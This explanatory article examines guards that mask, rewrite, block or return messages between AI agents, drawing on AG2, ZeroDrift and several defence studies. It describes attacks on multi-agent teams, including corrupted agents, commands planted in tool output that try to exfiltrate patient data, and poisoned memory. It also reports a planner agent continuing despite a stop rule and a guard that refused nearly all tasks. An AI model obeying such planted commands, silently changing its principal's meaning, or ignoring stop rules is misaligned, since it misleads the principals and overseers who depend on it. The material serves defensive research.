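# When an overseer rewrites an agent's message instead of blocking it

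## How a guard comes to rewrite messages between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by running other software or sending a message. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide up a job and message one another about it. For example, one agent might plan while another looks things up in a database. Each agent works for a person or organisation, called its principal. Two agents that exchange messages may have the same principal, as they might within one hospital's software, or principals who want different things, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a supplier's.

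Messages between agents can contain content that should not reach the recipient, such as a patient's phone number or an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page for an agent to repeat. Operators of these systems therefore use a guard, a program often built on a language model, to check messages against their policy before they are delivered. The simplest guards either deliver a message or block it. Others alter the message and deliver the new version under the sender's name, and the sender and recipient may both be unaware of the change. Editors and interpreters have long had to consider whether an altered message still means what its author meant and who should be told about the change.

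### The path of one message

Take a buyer's agent that writes to a supplier's agent:

> We can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March; another bidder is at $11.50.

The other bidder is a rival supplier, and its bid price is confidential. Suppose the buyer's company runs a guard with a rule against disclosing bid prices.

The steps between writing and delivery are easiest to follow in AG2, an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems. Its older branch, AG2 Classic, includes safeguards developed from Maris, a design that Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Safeguard-by-Development*. The operator writes a policy file in which each rule names a source agent, a destination agent, the data that must not pass between them and the action to take if the guard finds such data. When the sender's program calls its send function, a hook (a piece of code that runs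 at a fixed point inside another program) intercepts the text. If a rule covers that sender and recipient, the guard either checks the text against a pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits, or asks a language model to check it. Cui and colleagues run this model locally, without tools or outside connections, so a hostile message that fools it can do little damage. The model returns a verdict of "safe" or "danger", a list of the forbidden items it found and a short explanation. If the verdict is "danger", the guard takes the action in the rule.

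In the source code of AG2's *SafeguardEnforcer*, the hook that checks a message can also change it. The hook takes in a message and returns one, which the framework then sends on. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the hook returns the original; otherwise it returns a block notice or an edited text. The rest of the program treats any of these as the sender's message.

### What the guard can do

A guard has roughly seven options for the buyer's message. The entries below describe how each is usually set up, and an operator can add a notice to most of them.

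| Option | What the supplier's agent receives | What the buyer's agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The original | Nothing unusual |
| Deliver with a warning | The original, perhaps with the warning attached | Perhaps the warning |
| Mask | The original with a placeholder where the $11.50 stood | Nothing, unless the operator adds a notice |
| Rewrite | New wording under the buyer's agent's name | Nothing, unless the operator adds a notice |
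| Send back | Nothing yet | A refusal with the reason, so that it can revise |
| Block | Nothing, or a notice that the guard stopped a message | Nothing, or an error |
| Pass to a human | Nothing until a person decides | A delay |

The buyer's company, which is the principal, doesn't see any of this as it happens. It finds out from a log, if the guard keeps one and somebody reads it, or from the employee the guard passed the case to.

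Systems block messages in different ways. In the design by Cui and colleagues, the recipient of a blocked message gets a line reading "This message is blocked due to restricted data item found in the message." Other systems drop the message without telling the recipient. The guard in Cui and colleagues' design can also issue a warning, which flags the violation to the users but lets the original message through with the restricted data still in it.

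Most products offer only some of these options. *Bedrock Data launches Agent DLP to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this data-protection tool, updated in November 2026, can mask data or block an action when an agent breaks policy. SafeAI, a toolkit for developers, lets the operator choose a response for each type of data. Its sample policy blocks secrets sent between agents but only redacts personal details. Under that policy, if a support agent sends a customer's email address to an analytics agent, the analytics agent receives "Customer email is [EMAIL REDACTED]".

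### Four depths of change

A guard that alters text can change it to very different degrees. Masking replaces a span with a visible placeholder, as in "another bidder is at [PRICE REMOVED]." The supplier's agent can tell that something is missing, and roughly what. Deletion takes the span out and closes the gap, leaving "We can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March." That reads as a complete message, with no hint of the rival bid, which a supplier would like to know about before deciding whether to cut its price.

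Correction replaces one sentence or clause with another that satisfies the rule, so the buyer's message might end "we also have another offer". The deepest change is a whole new text:

> We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March.

All four versions keep the $11.50 confidential. The last one also drops "probably" and "if", which no rule required, and so turns a tentative offer into a firm one. Rewriting, as distinct from masking and deletion, starts with correction, where the guard begins to supply statements that the sender never made.

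How much of a message a guard has to rewrite depends partly on what its detector can find. ByteChef, a platform for automating workflows, has a masking step that "rewrites and forwards" a message (*Sanitize Text*), while its sister step blocks it. Masking works for email addresses, passwords, web links and similar items because the detector can identify the exact characters to cover. ByteChef has no masking version of its checks for off-topic content, sexual content or attempts to talk a model out of its rules, because those checks judge the text as a whole. An operator who wants to enforce a rule of that sort can either stop the message or write a different one. Promises fall in between. A guard could cover the word "guaranteed" in an investment pitch, but the remaining sentence would be close to nonsense.

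Masking can also be done by rewriting the message. AG2's *Safeguards* lists two ways to carry out the "mask" action, and the operator's policy file shows the same word for both. With a pattern, the program replaces only the matching characters. With a language model, the model writes the message out again with the sensitive parts replaced. In the code, this model is a separate agent named "mask_agent", whose one-sentence standing instruction is that it is responsible for masking sensitive information. If the model works as it should, the two methods give much the same result. But the model produces every word of the new version, and nothing in the procedure keeps the non-sensitive words unchanged. In the buyer's message, "probably" would remain only if the model happened to copy it.

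### Silent toward whom

A rewrite can be open to one party and hidden from another. If the guard replaces a span with a placeholder, the recipient knows that something is missing, but the sender may still believe that its full message arrived. When the guard instead sends the message back for revision, the recipient sees only the second draft, though the sender knows exactly what went wrong. A guard can also log every change and tell neither agent. The operator could then reconstruct everything, but the agents would continue from different records, one with "probably" where the other has "will". The principal may not know about the change either, since the operator who holds the log may be a different company.

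Different recipients can also get different versions of the same message. AG2's *Maris* demonstrates this with a small hospital system in which a data analyst agent retrieves patient records, an outreach agent writes text messages to the patients, and a planner coordinates. The planner has to know that the records have arrived but should not see phone or social security numbers, so the policy masks messages from the analyst to the planner. The outreach agent needs patient data, and no rule covers the analyst's messages to it. After the run, the planner's chat history contains no phone or social security numbers, while the outreach agent's history still contains them all.

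### What AG2 tells the recipient

For the operator, AG2 Classic prints a line of console output for each check, violation and action, naming the two agents and the action taken. For the recipient, the documentation describes only the replacement text, with no separate notice. A block is still obvious, because the recipient gets a block notice in place of the message. When a message is masked, the recipient has only the placeholder to go on, and is not guaranteed to learn how much else a language model changed. The documentation doesn't guarantee the sender any report either.

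In the hospital run, the planner had instructions to end the job if it detected a safeguard violation. The published trace shows that the job continued after the guard masked the analyst's message. The outreach agent called its text-message tool, and the guard then blocked the tool's output because it contained a planted command to email patient data to an outsider. The mask did not trigger the planner's stop rule, either because the masked text gave no clear sign of a violation or because the planner ignored the sign. The trace doesn't show which. This result would please an operator who wanted the job to finish, but not one who meant the stop rule to be followed.

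AG2 has since changed its design. In the current version (release 1.3.4 as of late November 2026), agents send a central hub "envelopes", records that each carry one message along with its sender and audience. AG2's *Overview* describes a gatekeeper that the hub consults before it accepts an envelope. According to AG2's *Governance & Audit*, the gatekeeper either allows the envelope or denies it with a reason, and a denial at the sending stage comes back to the sender as an error. This amounts to sending the message back, provided the sender's program does something useful with the error. The documented decisions do not include altering the text. Some blocking is still silent, because when the gatekeeper denies delivery to a particular agent at the later delivery stage, the hub skips that agent without telling it. The redesign may have had nothing to do with the merits of masking, and AG2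 keeps Classic installable and advises its existing users to stay on it.

### What ZeroDrift tells the recipient

ZeroDrift, an American startup that sells compliance checks for AI-written messages, goes further than masking. It launched Guard for Agents on 2 September 2026 at one cent per check (Gillin, 2026, *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*). A developer's program submits an agent's draft email, text message or Slack post to Guard before sending it. Guard compares the draft with rules that a language model has extracted from the client's policy documents, and returns any violation with its severity. Depending on the policy, it can also supply a replacement, recommend blocking the message or escalate it to a human reviewer. ZeroDrift aimed the launch at messages to customers, so the recipient will often be a person.

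ZeroDrift returns the replacement to the developer's program, so the customer decides what happens next. The program could show the replacement to the agent for approval or send it immediately. Customers can set the service to handle violations without any human involvement. ZeroDrift logs the original message, the rule it triggered, the action and the resulting output, so the customer can reconstruct any rewrite later. Gillin does not say that recipients are notified of a rewrite or can see the log.

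The model behind these checks is changing quickly. Guard launched on a preview of a model called Anchor 3.0, and three weeks later Gillin (2026) reported the launch of three models in *ZeroDrift launches three models for real-time AI compliance checks*. Guard builds on Command, a control centre that ZeroDrift released in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroDrift applies small language model to prevent AI-generated compliance violations* (2026), Command can pass, warn, repair or block, but it repairs only what an AI wrote. If an employee wrote the message, Command can block it, get a compliance officer's approval or return it to its author with suggested changes. A human author therefore has a say over the new wording and an agent has none, although the company has evidently already built a way to send messages back.

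Command checks a rewritten message again before releasing it, to reduce the chance that the correction introduces a new violation. This precaution is sensible but narrow. "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March" would pass a second check against the rule on bid prices, and so would the trimmed version, because neither contains the forbidden figure. The guard would have to compare the new text with the old one to catch the lost "probably". Command lets developers view the differences between the two, but in a sandbox for testing.

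### Why operators rewrite

The first advantage of rewriting a message instead of blocking it is that work continues. In the hospital system, blocking the analyst's message would have kept the planner from seeing the rest of the message as well as the phone numbers. In the buyer's case, a block protects the rival's price, but the buyer may lose a March delivery because of one clause at the end of a usable offer.

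Operators also want speed. A single agent can produce thousands of messages in seconds, SiliconANGLE noted, which makes manual review impractical. In its February launch announcement, ZeroDrift (2026) blamed such review for "weeks of delay". Its founder, Kumesh Aroomoogan, promised in Pulse 2.0's *ZeroDrift Raises $10 Million Seed Round To Build Compliance Infrastructure* that faulty messages would be "caught, explained, and corrected in real time before delivery". Sending a message back to its sender is much faster than review by a compliance department, but it requires another run of the sender's model and another check, and the second draft can fail as well. A rewrite by the guard avoids the retry. According to Aroomoogan, early attempts with a general-purpose model took more than ten seconds to detect and rewrite each violation, while ZeroDrift's smaller model needs less than one. These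 are a vendor's reasons. Aroomoogan said of the product, "We're not guaranteeing anything," and the company had not released detailed detection or false-positive figures when Command launched.

Another reason to alter messages, and the one Cui and colleagues put first, is to prevent leaks. In a group chat where every message goes to every agent, one compromised agent can collect everything the others say and ask them for more. Their guard stopped all the leaks in their tests while most tasks still succeeded. But blocking a message keeps a secret at least as well as masking part of it, so altering is better only if the rest of the message is worth delivering.

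The case for rewriting a message rather than sending it back is stronger, at least when an attacker may control the sender. Such a sender has no incentive to write a clean second draft, and the guard's explanation for the refusal might help it disguise the data better. A guard that makes the change itself doesn't need the sender's cooperation. Most of that advantage disappears when the sender is honest and has made a mistake, as the buyer's agent did. The buyer's agent could remove the $11.50 itself, and it can judge better than the guard how firm the offer was meant to be.

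## What rewriting achieves compared with blocking and sending back

Researchers have tested only indirectly whether a guard should fix a message itself or leave that to the sender. In most experiments, they add a guard to a team of agents that share a task, such as writing a program or answering an exam question, then corrupt one or two of the agents and count how often the team still gets the right answer. In a smaller group, the guard sends its objection back to the model that wrote the text or planned the action, and that model tries again. None of these agents is bargaining over a price, so the results may not fully apply to a message like the buyer's.

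### Correcting a faulty colleague

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that later studies use as a reference point. The agents in its tests of remedies used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the exact numbers are out of date.

In one method of making an agent faulty, a language model rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that it kept doing its job but made mistakes that the other agents would struggle to notice. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones.

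The two remedies, the Inspector and the Challenger, mirror the two faults. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message in the team, checks it for errors and corrects it, so recipients work from the corrected text. The Challenger is an instruction, added to every existing agent, to question what it receives. Recipients still get the original message and can object to it, so any correction comes out of the conversation.

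The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that Self-collab solved when its coder was faulty. Self-collab is a coding system in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence.

| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's instructions corrupted | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered in transit | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

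When instructions were corrupted, the Inspector recovered about 95% of the lost accuracy and the Challenger about 83%. The Challenger did better when messages were altered in transit. These gaps amount to six or seven problems out of 164, and Huang and colleagues do not conclude which remedy suits which fault. The Inspector did no visible harm when every agent was sound, which is reassuring because it handles every message.

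The bottom row also shows a risk of rewriting. The program that inserted the errors was in the same position a guard would be, and the other agents did not know about it. A rewriter that got a fifth of the lines wrong could do comparable damage. These errors were deliberate, though, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

The damage a fault does depends on the task. Across the six systems Huang and colleagues tested, a faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points in code generation but only 4.7 in translation. They note that agents often overlook each other's errors in more subjective tasks, which lack a strict standard of correctness. A message like the buyer's is closer to translation than to code in this respect, because removing "probably" doesn't cause an obvious failure such as a crash.

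They also found cases where an added error improved the result. In one, an agent spotted the planted mistake and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug the agent hadn't mentioned. If a guard had quietly corrected the obvious mistake, there would have been no reason to look at the code again.

### The Inspector on newer models

Two later studies retested the Inspector on newer models, with mixed results. Both compared it with a method of their own, so the researchers had little incentive to tune it. Both studies report attack success, the share of agents that give the wrong answer or behave harmfully after three rounds of discussion.

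Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, planted misleading arguments in discussions of common-sense questions. With agents based on GPT-4o-mini, the Inspector cut attack success from 59.3% to 26.9%. With the larger Qwen3-235B, it cut attack success only from 79.3% to 76.3%. On school mathematics, attacks on the Qwen3 agents succeeded more often with the Inspector (16.1%) than with no defence (11.0%).

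*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on harder mathematics. In all four layouts tested for connecting GPT-4o-mini agents, the Inspector raised attack success, from between 23% and 27% without a defence to between 39% and 42%. The Challenger did about as badly. But when the attack was a command planted in a tool's output, the Inspector cut attack success from over 40% to under 20% in all four layouts.

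A likely explanation is that a planted command looks out of place, so a guard can spot it without understanding the task. To correct a wrong step in a proof, the guard has to do the mathematics itself, and it can make mistakes. If so, a rewriting guard is most reliable on content that a simpler guard could mask or cut, and least reliable when it has to work out the correct content itself.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

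*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective rewriter called STAR. Each team has five agents, and an attacker controls two of them. The agents discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds and then vote. In the harder tests, the two corrupted agents coordinate by endorsing each other's arguments or adding new ones for the same wrong answer.

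After each round, STAR splits every reply into sentences. A language model acting as fact-checker receives the sentences along with the question, and labels each one true or false with a confidence between 0 and 1. For each false sentence it also names the misleading claim and writes a correct statement. STAR then gives the agent a suspicion score:

> suspicion = the sum of the confidence scores of all sentences judged false

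STAR treats an agent that scores above 0.3 as a suspect. It inserts the corrections into the suspect's reply and keeps the sentences that passed. It ignores suspects in the final vote.

In one published example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer is "concert", and the attacker wants "building". The corrupted agent writes three sentences. The fact-checker accepts the first two and rejects the third with a confidence of 0.40, which is enough to put the agent over the threshold. The rejected sentence concludes that the building's own need for electricity is what matters. Its replacement gives the band's instruments and amplifiers as the reason, "not the building's infrastructure itself". But the accepted opening sentence, which already attributes the need for electricity to the building, stays in, so the recipients get a message that supports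 "building" at the start and "concert" at the end.

The text STAR inserts gives recipients both the corrected claim and the reason for the correction. Luo and colleagues include the reason so that honest agents can recognise similar claims from the attacker's other agent. But STAR has no step that informs the sender. This would matter to an honest agent that made one mistake, because it can lose its vote over a single false sentence. STAR caught more than 70% of the corrupted agents with every model and question set, but that figure doesn't account for honest agents it wrongly flagged.

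The experiment covers three sets of questions, three models and two types of attack, or eighteen combinations. The averages separate the effect of correcting messages from the effect of ignoring votes:

| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Ignore suspects' votes only | 45.0% |
| Correct suspects' messages only | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Correcting messages produced most of the improvement, but it roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. The Challenger and Inspector together increased the amount of text by 40% and scored lower than STAR in all eighteen combinations.

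Luo and colleagues also compared STAR with G-Safeguard, which isolates suspicious agents instead of correcting them. G-Safeguard averaged 57.9%, but it beat STAR in three of the six combinations that used logic puzzles. The two methods identify suspicious agents differently, so some of STAR's lead may come from better detection.

Another reason to be careful about crediting the rewriting is that STAR's fact-checker sees the exam question and writes down what it takes to be the truth. In effect, it is a sixth, honest participant whose answers appear in the suspects' messages. It might do just as well by posting its corrections under its own name and leaving the original messages alone. The researchers tested STAR without the corrections and without the voting rule, but neither test shows whether it would.

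### Repairing a message or cutting it out

PropGuard allows a cleaner comparison, because Yan and colleagues kept the detection method mostly fixed and changed the remedy. PropGuard traces harmful content back through the conversation to the point where it entered. It repairs that point, for example by cleaning an agent's memory or regenerating a tool's output, and then reruns the steps after it, so the agents there write their messages again from clean input. In the alternative version, the guard only cut out the contaminated material.

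The table gives the percentage of tasks on which most agents in the team gave the right answer or resisted the attack.

| Type of attack | No defence | Cut out | Repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Commands in tool output | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| False entries in memory | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

Removal gave most of the benefit, and repair added another seven to ten points. This supports the operators' argument that altering a message lets work continue, but the gain over removal is fairly modest. That gain also doesn't come purely from rewriting, because although PropGuard sometimes regenerates a response at the source, the agents downstream write their own second drafts.

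INFA-Guard changes the messages of honest agents as well. Zhou and colleagues distinguish attackers from "infected" agents, which start out with the right answer and change it after reading the attackers' messages. When a guard dealt only with the attackers, the infected agents kept spreading the wrong answer. INFA-Guard therefore has a language model check an infected agent's reply and remove the malicious content. It replaces an attacking agent and its reply with a copy of an honest agent and that agent's reply, so the other agents may receive the same view twice under two names.

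When Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of INFA-Guard one at a time, removing this remedy weakened the defense most. Attack success rose to 12.9%, and the share of tasks on which the team resisted the attack fell to 86.5%. But an infected agent's message accurately reports the answer the agent has reached, so correcting it hides from the recipients that the agent changed its answer. That information would be useful to anyone trying to find out how far an attack had spread.

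### Right answers and changed meanings

All of these experiments score the team's result. They do not measure fidelity, which is how closely a changed message matches the original in content and effect. Low fidelity is intended in the stadium example, where the corrupted agent argued for "building" and STAR's correction reversed that position. The reversal is an improvement because the question has a right answer that the researchers know.

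The buyer's message can't be checked against a known correct answer. Suppose the guard delivers "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March" and the supplier accepts. An experiment would record a success whether it counted completed deals or leaked bid prices. The buyer's company might still be unhappy, because it had meant to keep its options open while a rival was offering $11.50. The same problem arises whenever a message reports uncertainty, makes a promise or states a preference, because such a message conveys the sender's own position.

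The results support rewriting most strongly when agents share a task with checkable answers, an attacker may control the sender, and the guard is good enough at the task to recognise a mistake. A guard that is weak at the task can make things worse, as the Inspector did in mathematics.

### The guard's draft against the sender's own

The closest direct comparison between rewriting and sending back comes from a company that sells a rewriting guard. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) collected 4,276 answers that four language models gave to prompts about law, finance, healthcare, programming and other subjects. A scoring system rated each answer on eight criteria, including safety, privacy and reliability. They then put the 426 answers that scored below 7 out of 10 through three procedures, each with up to three attempts.

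In blind retry, the system discarded the answer and asked the original model again without saying what was wrong. In self-revision, the original model received the scores and explanations and revised its own text. In the guard's rewriting, a separate safety-tuned model received the feedback and wrote the new version. These texts were answers to prompts rather than messages between agents, but an operator overseeing agents also has to choose between rewriting and sending back.

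| | Passed, all eight criteria | Passed, five fixable criteria | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 | Not given |
| Self-revision with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 | 0.872 |
| Guard's rewriting | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 | 0.758 |

The "fixable" column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of answers failed regardless of the model. Verma and colleagues regard these failures as built into how current models write. Scores for accountability, which includes naming sources and acknowledging that an AI wrote the text, fell after revision.

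The guard's rewrites were by far the most likely to pass the check, but they were also the least useful. GPT-5.2 gave the original answers an average usefulness score of 4.70, and the guard's versions scored 22.3% lower. Self-revised answers scored slightly higher than the originals. Verma and colleagues found no clear difference in usefulness between self-revision and blind retry (p = 0.177). That test doesn't compare self-revision with the originals, but the higher average shows no sign of a loss.

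The similarity score turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. The guard's versions were less similar to the originals than the self-revised ones were. This score is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring fidelity, but it is a weak measure. "We can probably take 500 units" and "We will take 500 units" share a topic and most of their words, so they would probably get a high score even though the second removes the uncertainty.

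Of the 169 answers that still failed after self-revision, 21 had become worse, which is 12.4% of the failures and about 5% of all 426 answers. Verma and colleagues give no matching count for the guard's rewriting.

The comparison has two weaknesses, one that may make rewriting look worse than it is and one that may make it look better. The guard's writer was a different model from the ones that wrote the originals, based on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and it may be a weaker writer than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. If so, the loss of usefulness comes from the choice of model, and a better rewriter would lose less. The company's writer, meanwhile, was told to satisfy all eight of the criteria that the company's scorer then applied. Some of the 96.9% may reflect that overlap, and the researchers did not check the scores against human judgments.

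Programming shows both weaknesses. It accounted for 175 of the 426 failures, and the guard's rewrites passed 93.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for self-revision. But the usefulness rating covers qualities such as completeness and tone, and does not test whether the rewritten code runs.

### Sending a plan back before it runs

A guard can also send back an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guard, TRIAD. It checks planned tool calls rather than messages, though sending a message is often a tool call.

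At each step the agent states what it intends to do next. The guard, a small language model trained for this purpose, reads the plan together with the user's task and the history so far. It then explains its assessment and gives one of three decisions:

- **Proceed:** the agent carries out the action.
- **Update:** the guard's explanation goes into the agent's working context, the agent writes a new plan, and the guard checks again, up to three times.
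- **Refuse:** the agent declines the task and stops.

"Update" is for cases where a legitimate task is mixed with a hostile instruction. The agent should drop the hostile part and carry on with the rest. The guard never writes the plan itself.

Sun and colleagues tested four agents on 51 ordinary tasks, each paired with 40 hostile instructions. When the hostile instruction arrived in a tool's output, unguarded agents carried it out 69.0% of the time and completed 41.5% of the users' tasks. With TRIAD, agents carried it out 7.8% of the time and completed 72.7% of the tasks. When the instruction was in the user's request, the rate at which agents carried it out fell from 79.9% to 13.0% with TRIAD, and task completion rose from 15.4% to 64.5%.

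The loop doesn't work with just any guard. The researchers tested an existing guard, trained to rate the safety of tool calls, in the same loop with one of the four agents. Attacks through tool output succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the agent refused 94.6% of the time and completed 0.6% of the tasks. The model that TRIAD's guard was trained from also leaned heavily toward refusal. Training made it slightly more permissive toward attacks and much better at recognising when a plan was worth saving.

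The guard asked for an update 1,885 times, and in 93.4% of these cases it reached a final decision after one more draft. Some of those decisions were refusals, so the 93.4% is not a success rate. The extra drafts and checks still take time, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

These results narrow the earlier argument that a guard can't rely on a sender under attack to revise its own message. The agents in these tests were working for the user but had read something hostile, and most recovered when the guard explained the problem. TRIAD's tests don't include agents whose standing instructions come from the attacker, like the corrupted agents in the STAR experiments, so the argument may still hold for such agents.

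The evidence for ordinary mistakes is more modest. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on office tasks such as managing calendars and handling customer orders. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform is part of the benchmark. Their guard checks each tool call for missing information, skipped steps and pointless repetition. It returns a faulty call to the agent with specific feedback, such as the name of a missing field. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call and alerts a human, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

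This recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Sending back therefore rarely disturbed work that was already correct, but about four out of five failures remained. That makes the handover to a human useful, because the guard doesn't have to invent a fix when the agent can't correct its own mistake.

In RAIL Guard's separate test on tool calls, revision also added little benefit. Agents made unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs without a guard, 7.7% when a guard checked calls before they ran, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise its plan. The difference between the last two rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). Agents attempted only 31 revisions in 1,600 runs, so the test was unlikely to detect a small effect. None of the 31 led to a different unsafe call.

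### When feedback fails to help

Sending a message back relies on the sender to use the explanation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with guards that predict an action's consequences before an agent takes it. In one arrangement, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, the guard blocked proposed actions it predicted to be unsafe and returned them with feedback for revision.

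Optional advice changed agents' behaviour without reliably improving it. On digital office tasks, agents that asked for a prediction changed their action about nine times out of ten, but safety improved in only none to a fifth of the relevant cases, depending on the model. Compulsory checks did better, raising all four models' safety scores on these tasks by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though three of the four completed less of their work. Results on simulated household tasks were mixed.

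The researchers then tampered with the feedback. When they replaced the guard's explanation with irrelevant text for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and task completion dropped by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions completely, safety reached 90.1 out of 100, but task completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

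A good part of the safety gain seems to have come from stopping the agent, whatever reason it received. The accurate explanation helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. The RAIL Guard results are consistent with this. Blind retry fixed 79.8% of the failures on the fixable criteria, and feedback raised that to 86.6%.

So if the buyer's agent leaves the $11.50 out of its second draft, that is weak evidence that it understood the objection. It might have removed the price and kept the rest, or written a vaguer message that happened to pass. To find out whether the explanation makes a difference, an operator could run the same test as Zhao and colleagues, by sending some harmless test messages back with an irrelevant reason and comparing the second drafts.

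Their compulsory checks also used 6.3 times as much text per office task as an unguarded agent. Much of that text went to predicting consequences and to repeated revisions over long tasks. Checking a message against a rule that forbids disclosing bid prices requires no prediction, and sending back one short message would use far less text.

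## When a rewrite keeps the sender's meaning

Similarity scores can miss a change from "can probably" to "will". A better measure of fidelity has to check each part of a message's meaning separately, because a rewrite can keep some parts and lose others.

### What a message carries

Wording is the easiest part of a message to compare and usually the least important. A supplier would treat "delivery by 1 March" and "delivery no later than 1 March" as the same. But exact wording matters in quotations, passwords, program code and some contract clauses.

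A message's factual content is what must be true for the message to be true. In the buyer's message, this includes a quantity, a price, a date and the rival's bid.

People can use the same content to perform different acts. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people use sentences to promise, warn, bet and order as well as to describe. Philosophers now call the kind of act an utterance performs its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction or an order. Similarly, "We will take 500 units" could be a forecast, a promise or the acceptance of an offer. The buyer's original message was closer to an invitation to make a deal, which is different from all three.

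Messages that perform the same act can still differ in strength. On Robert Stalnaker's account, asserting something means asking the listener to rule out some possibilities. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, applies this to rewriting. A reader of "the effect may persist" can still allow that it disappears, while a reader of "the effect will persist" has to rule that out. Kaliutau also draws on Paul Grice's point that a stronger claim needs more evidence, even if it is true. So a guard that changes "may" to "will" attributes to the buyer's agent a confidence that the agent may have had no grounds for.

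Some philosophers define assertion as a commitment. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) distinguishes two versions. In the one associated with C. S. Peirce, speakers are liable if their claim turns out to be false. The one associated with Robert Brandom concerns what speakers must do when someone challenges their claim. Shapiro finds Brandom's version easier to defend. In either version, changing "can probably" to "will" makes the buyer's agent responsible for a stronger claim.

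A message also has a purpose. The buyer's agent mentioned the $11.50 to get the supplier to cut its price. Rewriting this as "We also have another offer" removes the figure but still puts some pressure on the supplier. Purpose is the hardest of these for a guard to check, because much of the evidence for it is outside the text.

### Whose intent counts

An agent's aim, meaning only what its instructions and its work so far have it trying to achieve, can differ from its principal's aim. The buyer's agent might be trying to secure a March delivery while the company would rather wait for a better price. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies to such cases the old economic idea that people who delegate work often know less about it than those who do it, and that the two may want different things. The principal doesn't automatically see an agent's instructions,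 tools or intermediate reasoning. To be fully informed, the principal would have to read every step, which would defeat much of the point of delegating.

The standard for a faithful rewrite can reasonably depend on what the message does. If an agent reports that it found three matching records, a faithful rewrite keeps that finding, even if the principal would have preferred a different one. If the agent makes an offer, it is using the principal's authority, so the principal's wishes should count for more. The buyer's message contains both a tentative offer on the company's behalf and a factual report about a rival.

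The supplier sees only the text and can't see what either party intended. It will read the text in the ordinary way, so a comparison of two versions should start with what each would ordinarily mean.

### Two exact tests

By one test, a rewrite has the same meaning as the original if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

Kaliutau suggests another test, which is to look for a situation that the source permits but the rewrite rules out. If a passage gives a mineral's water content as "roughly 1.5 percent" and an editor writes "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent would fit the source but contradict the edit. The test doesn't require the real value, so a guard can apply it without finding out whether the buyer will place the order.

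The two tests are closely related. Let A be the set of situations in which the original is true, and B the set in which the rewrite is true. The original entails the rewrite if every situation in A is also in B:

> A ⊆ B

Mutual entailment requires A = B, meaning that the original message and the rewrite are true in exactly the same situations. Kaliutau's method searches for a situation in A but outside B, which catches a rewrite that claims too much. Catching a rewrite that leaves something out requires also searching for a situation in B but outside A. Searching both ways is equivalent in principle to testing for mutual entailment, but in practice it is easier to show a colleague one counterexample than to prove that none exists.

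The table applies the tests to the four altered versions of the buyer's message, reading the placeholder as "some price".

| Version delivered | Original entails it? | It entails the original? | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…another bidder is at [PRICE REMOVED]" | Yes | No | The rival bids $13; only the new version allows this |
| Rival clause deleted | Yes | No | There is no rival; only the new version allows this |
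| "…we also have another offer" | Yes | No | The rival bids $13; only the new version allows this |
| "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March" | No | No | The buyer's finance department rejects the order; only the original allows this |

None of the versions passes in both directions, and none could, since the rule requires the guard to withhold something the original disclosed. The first three only leave things out, so everything in them follows from what the buyer's agent wrote. But the last adds a claim that the agent did not make. If the supplier delivers on time and the finance department has said no, the new text is false, even though the original was only cautious.

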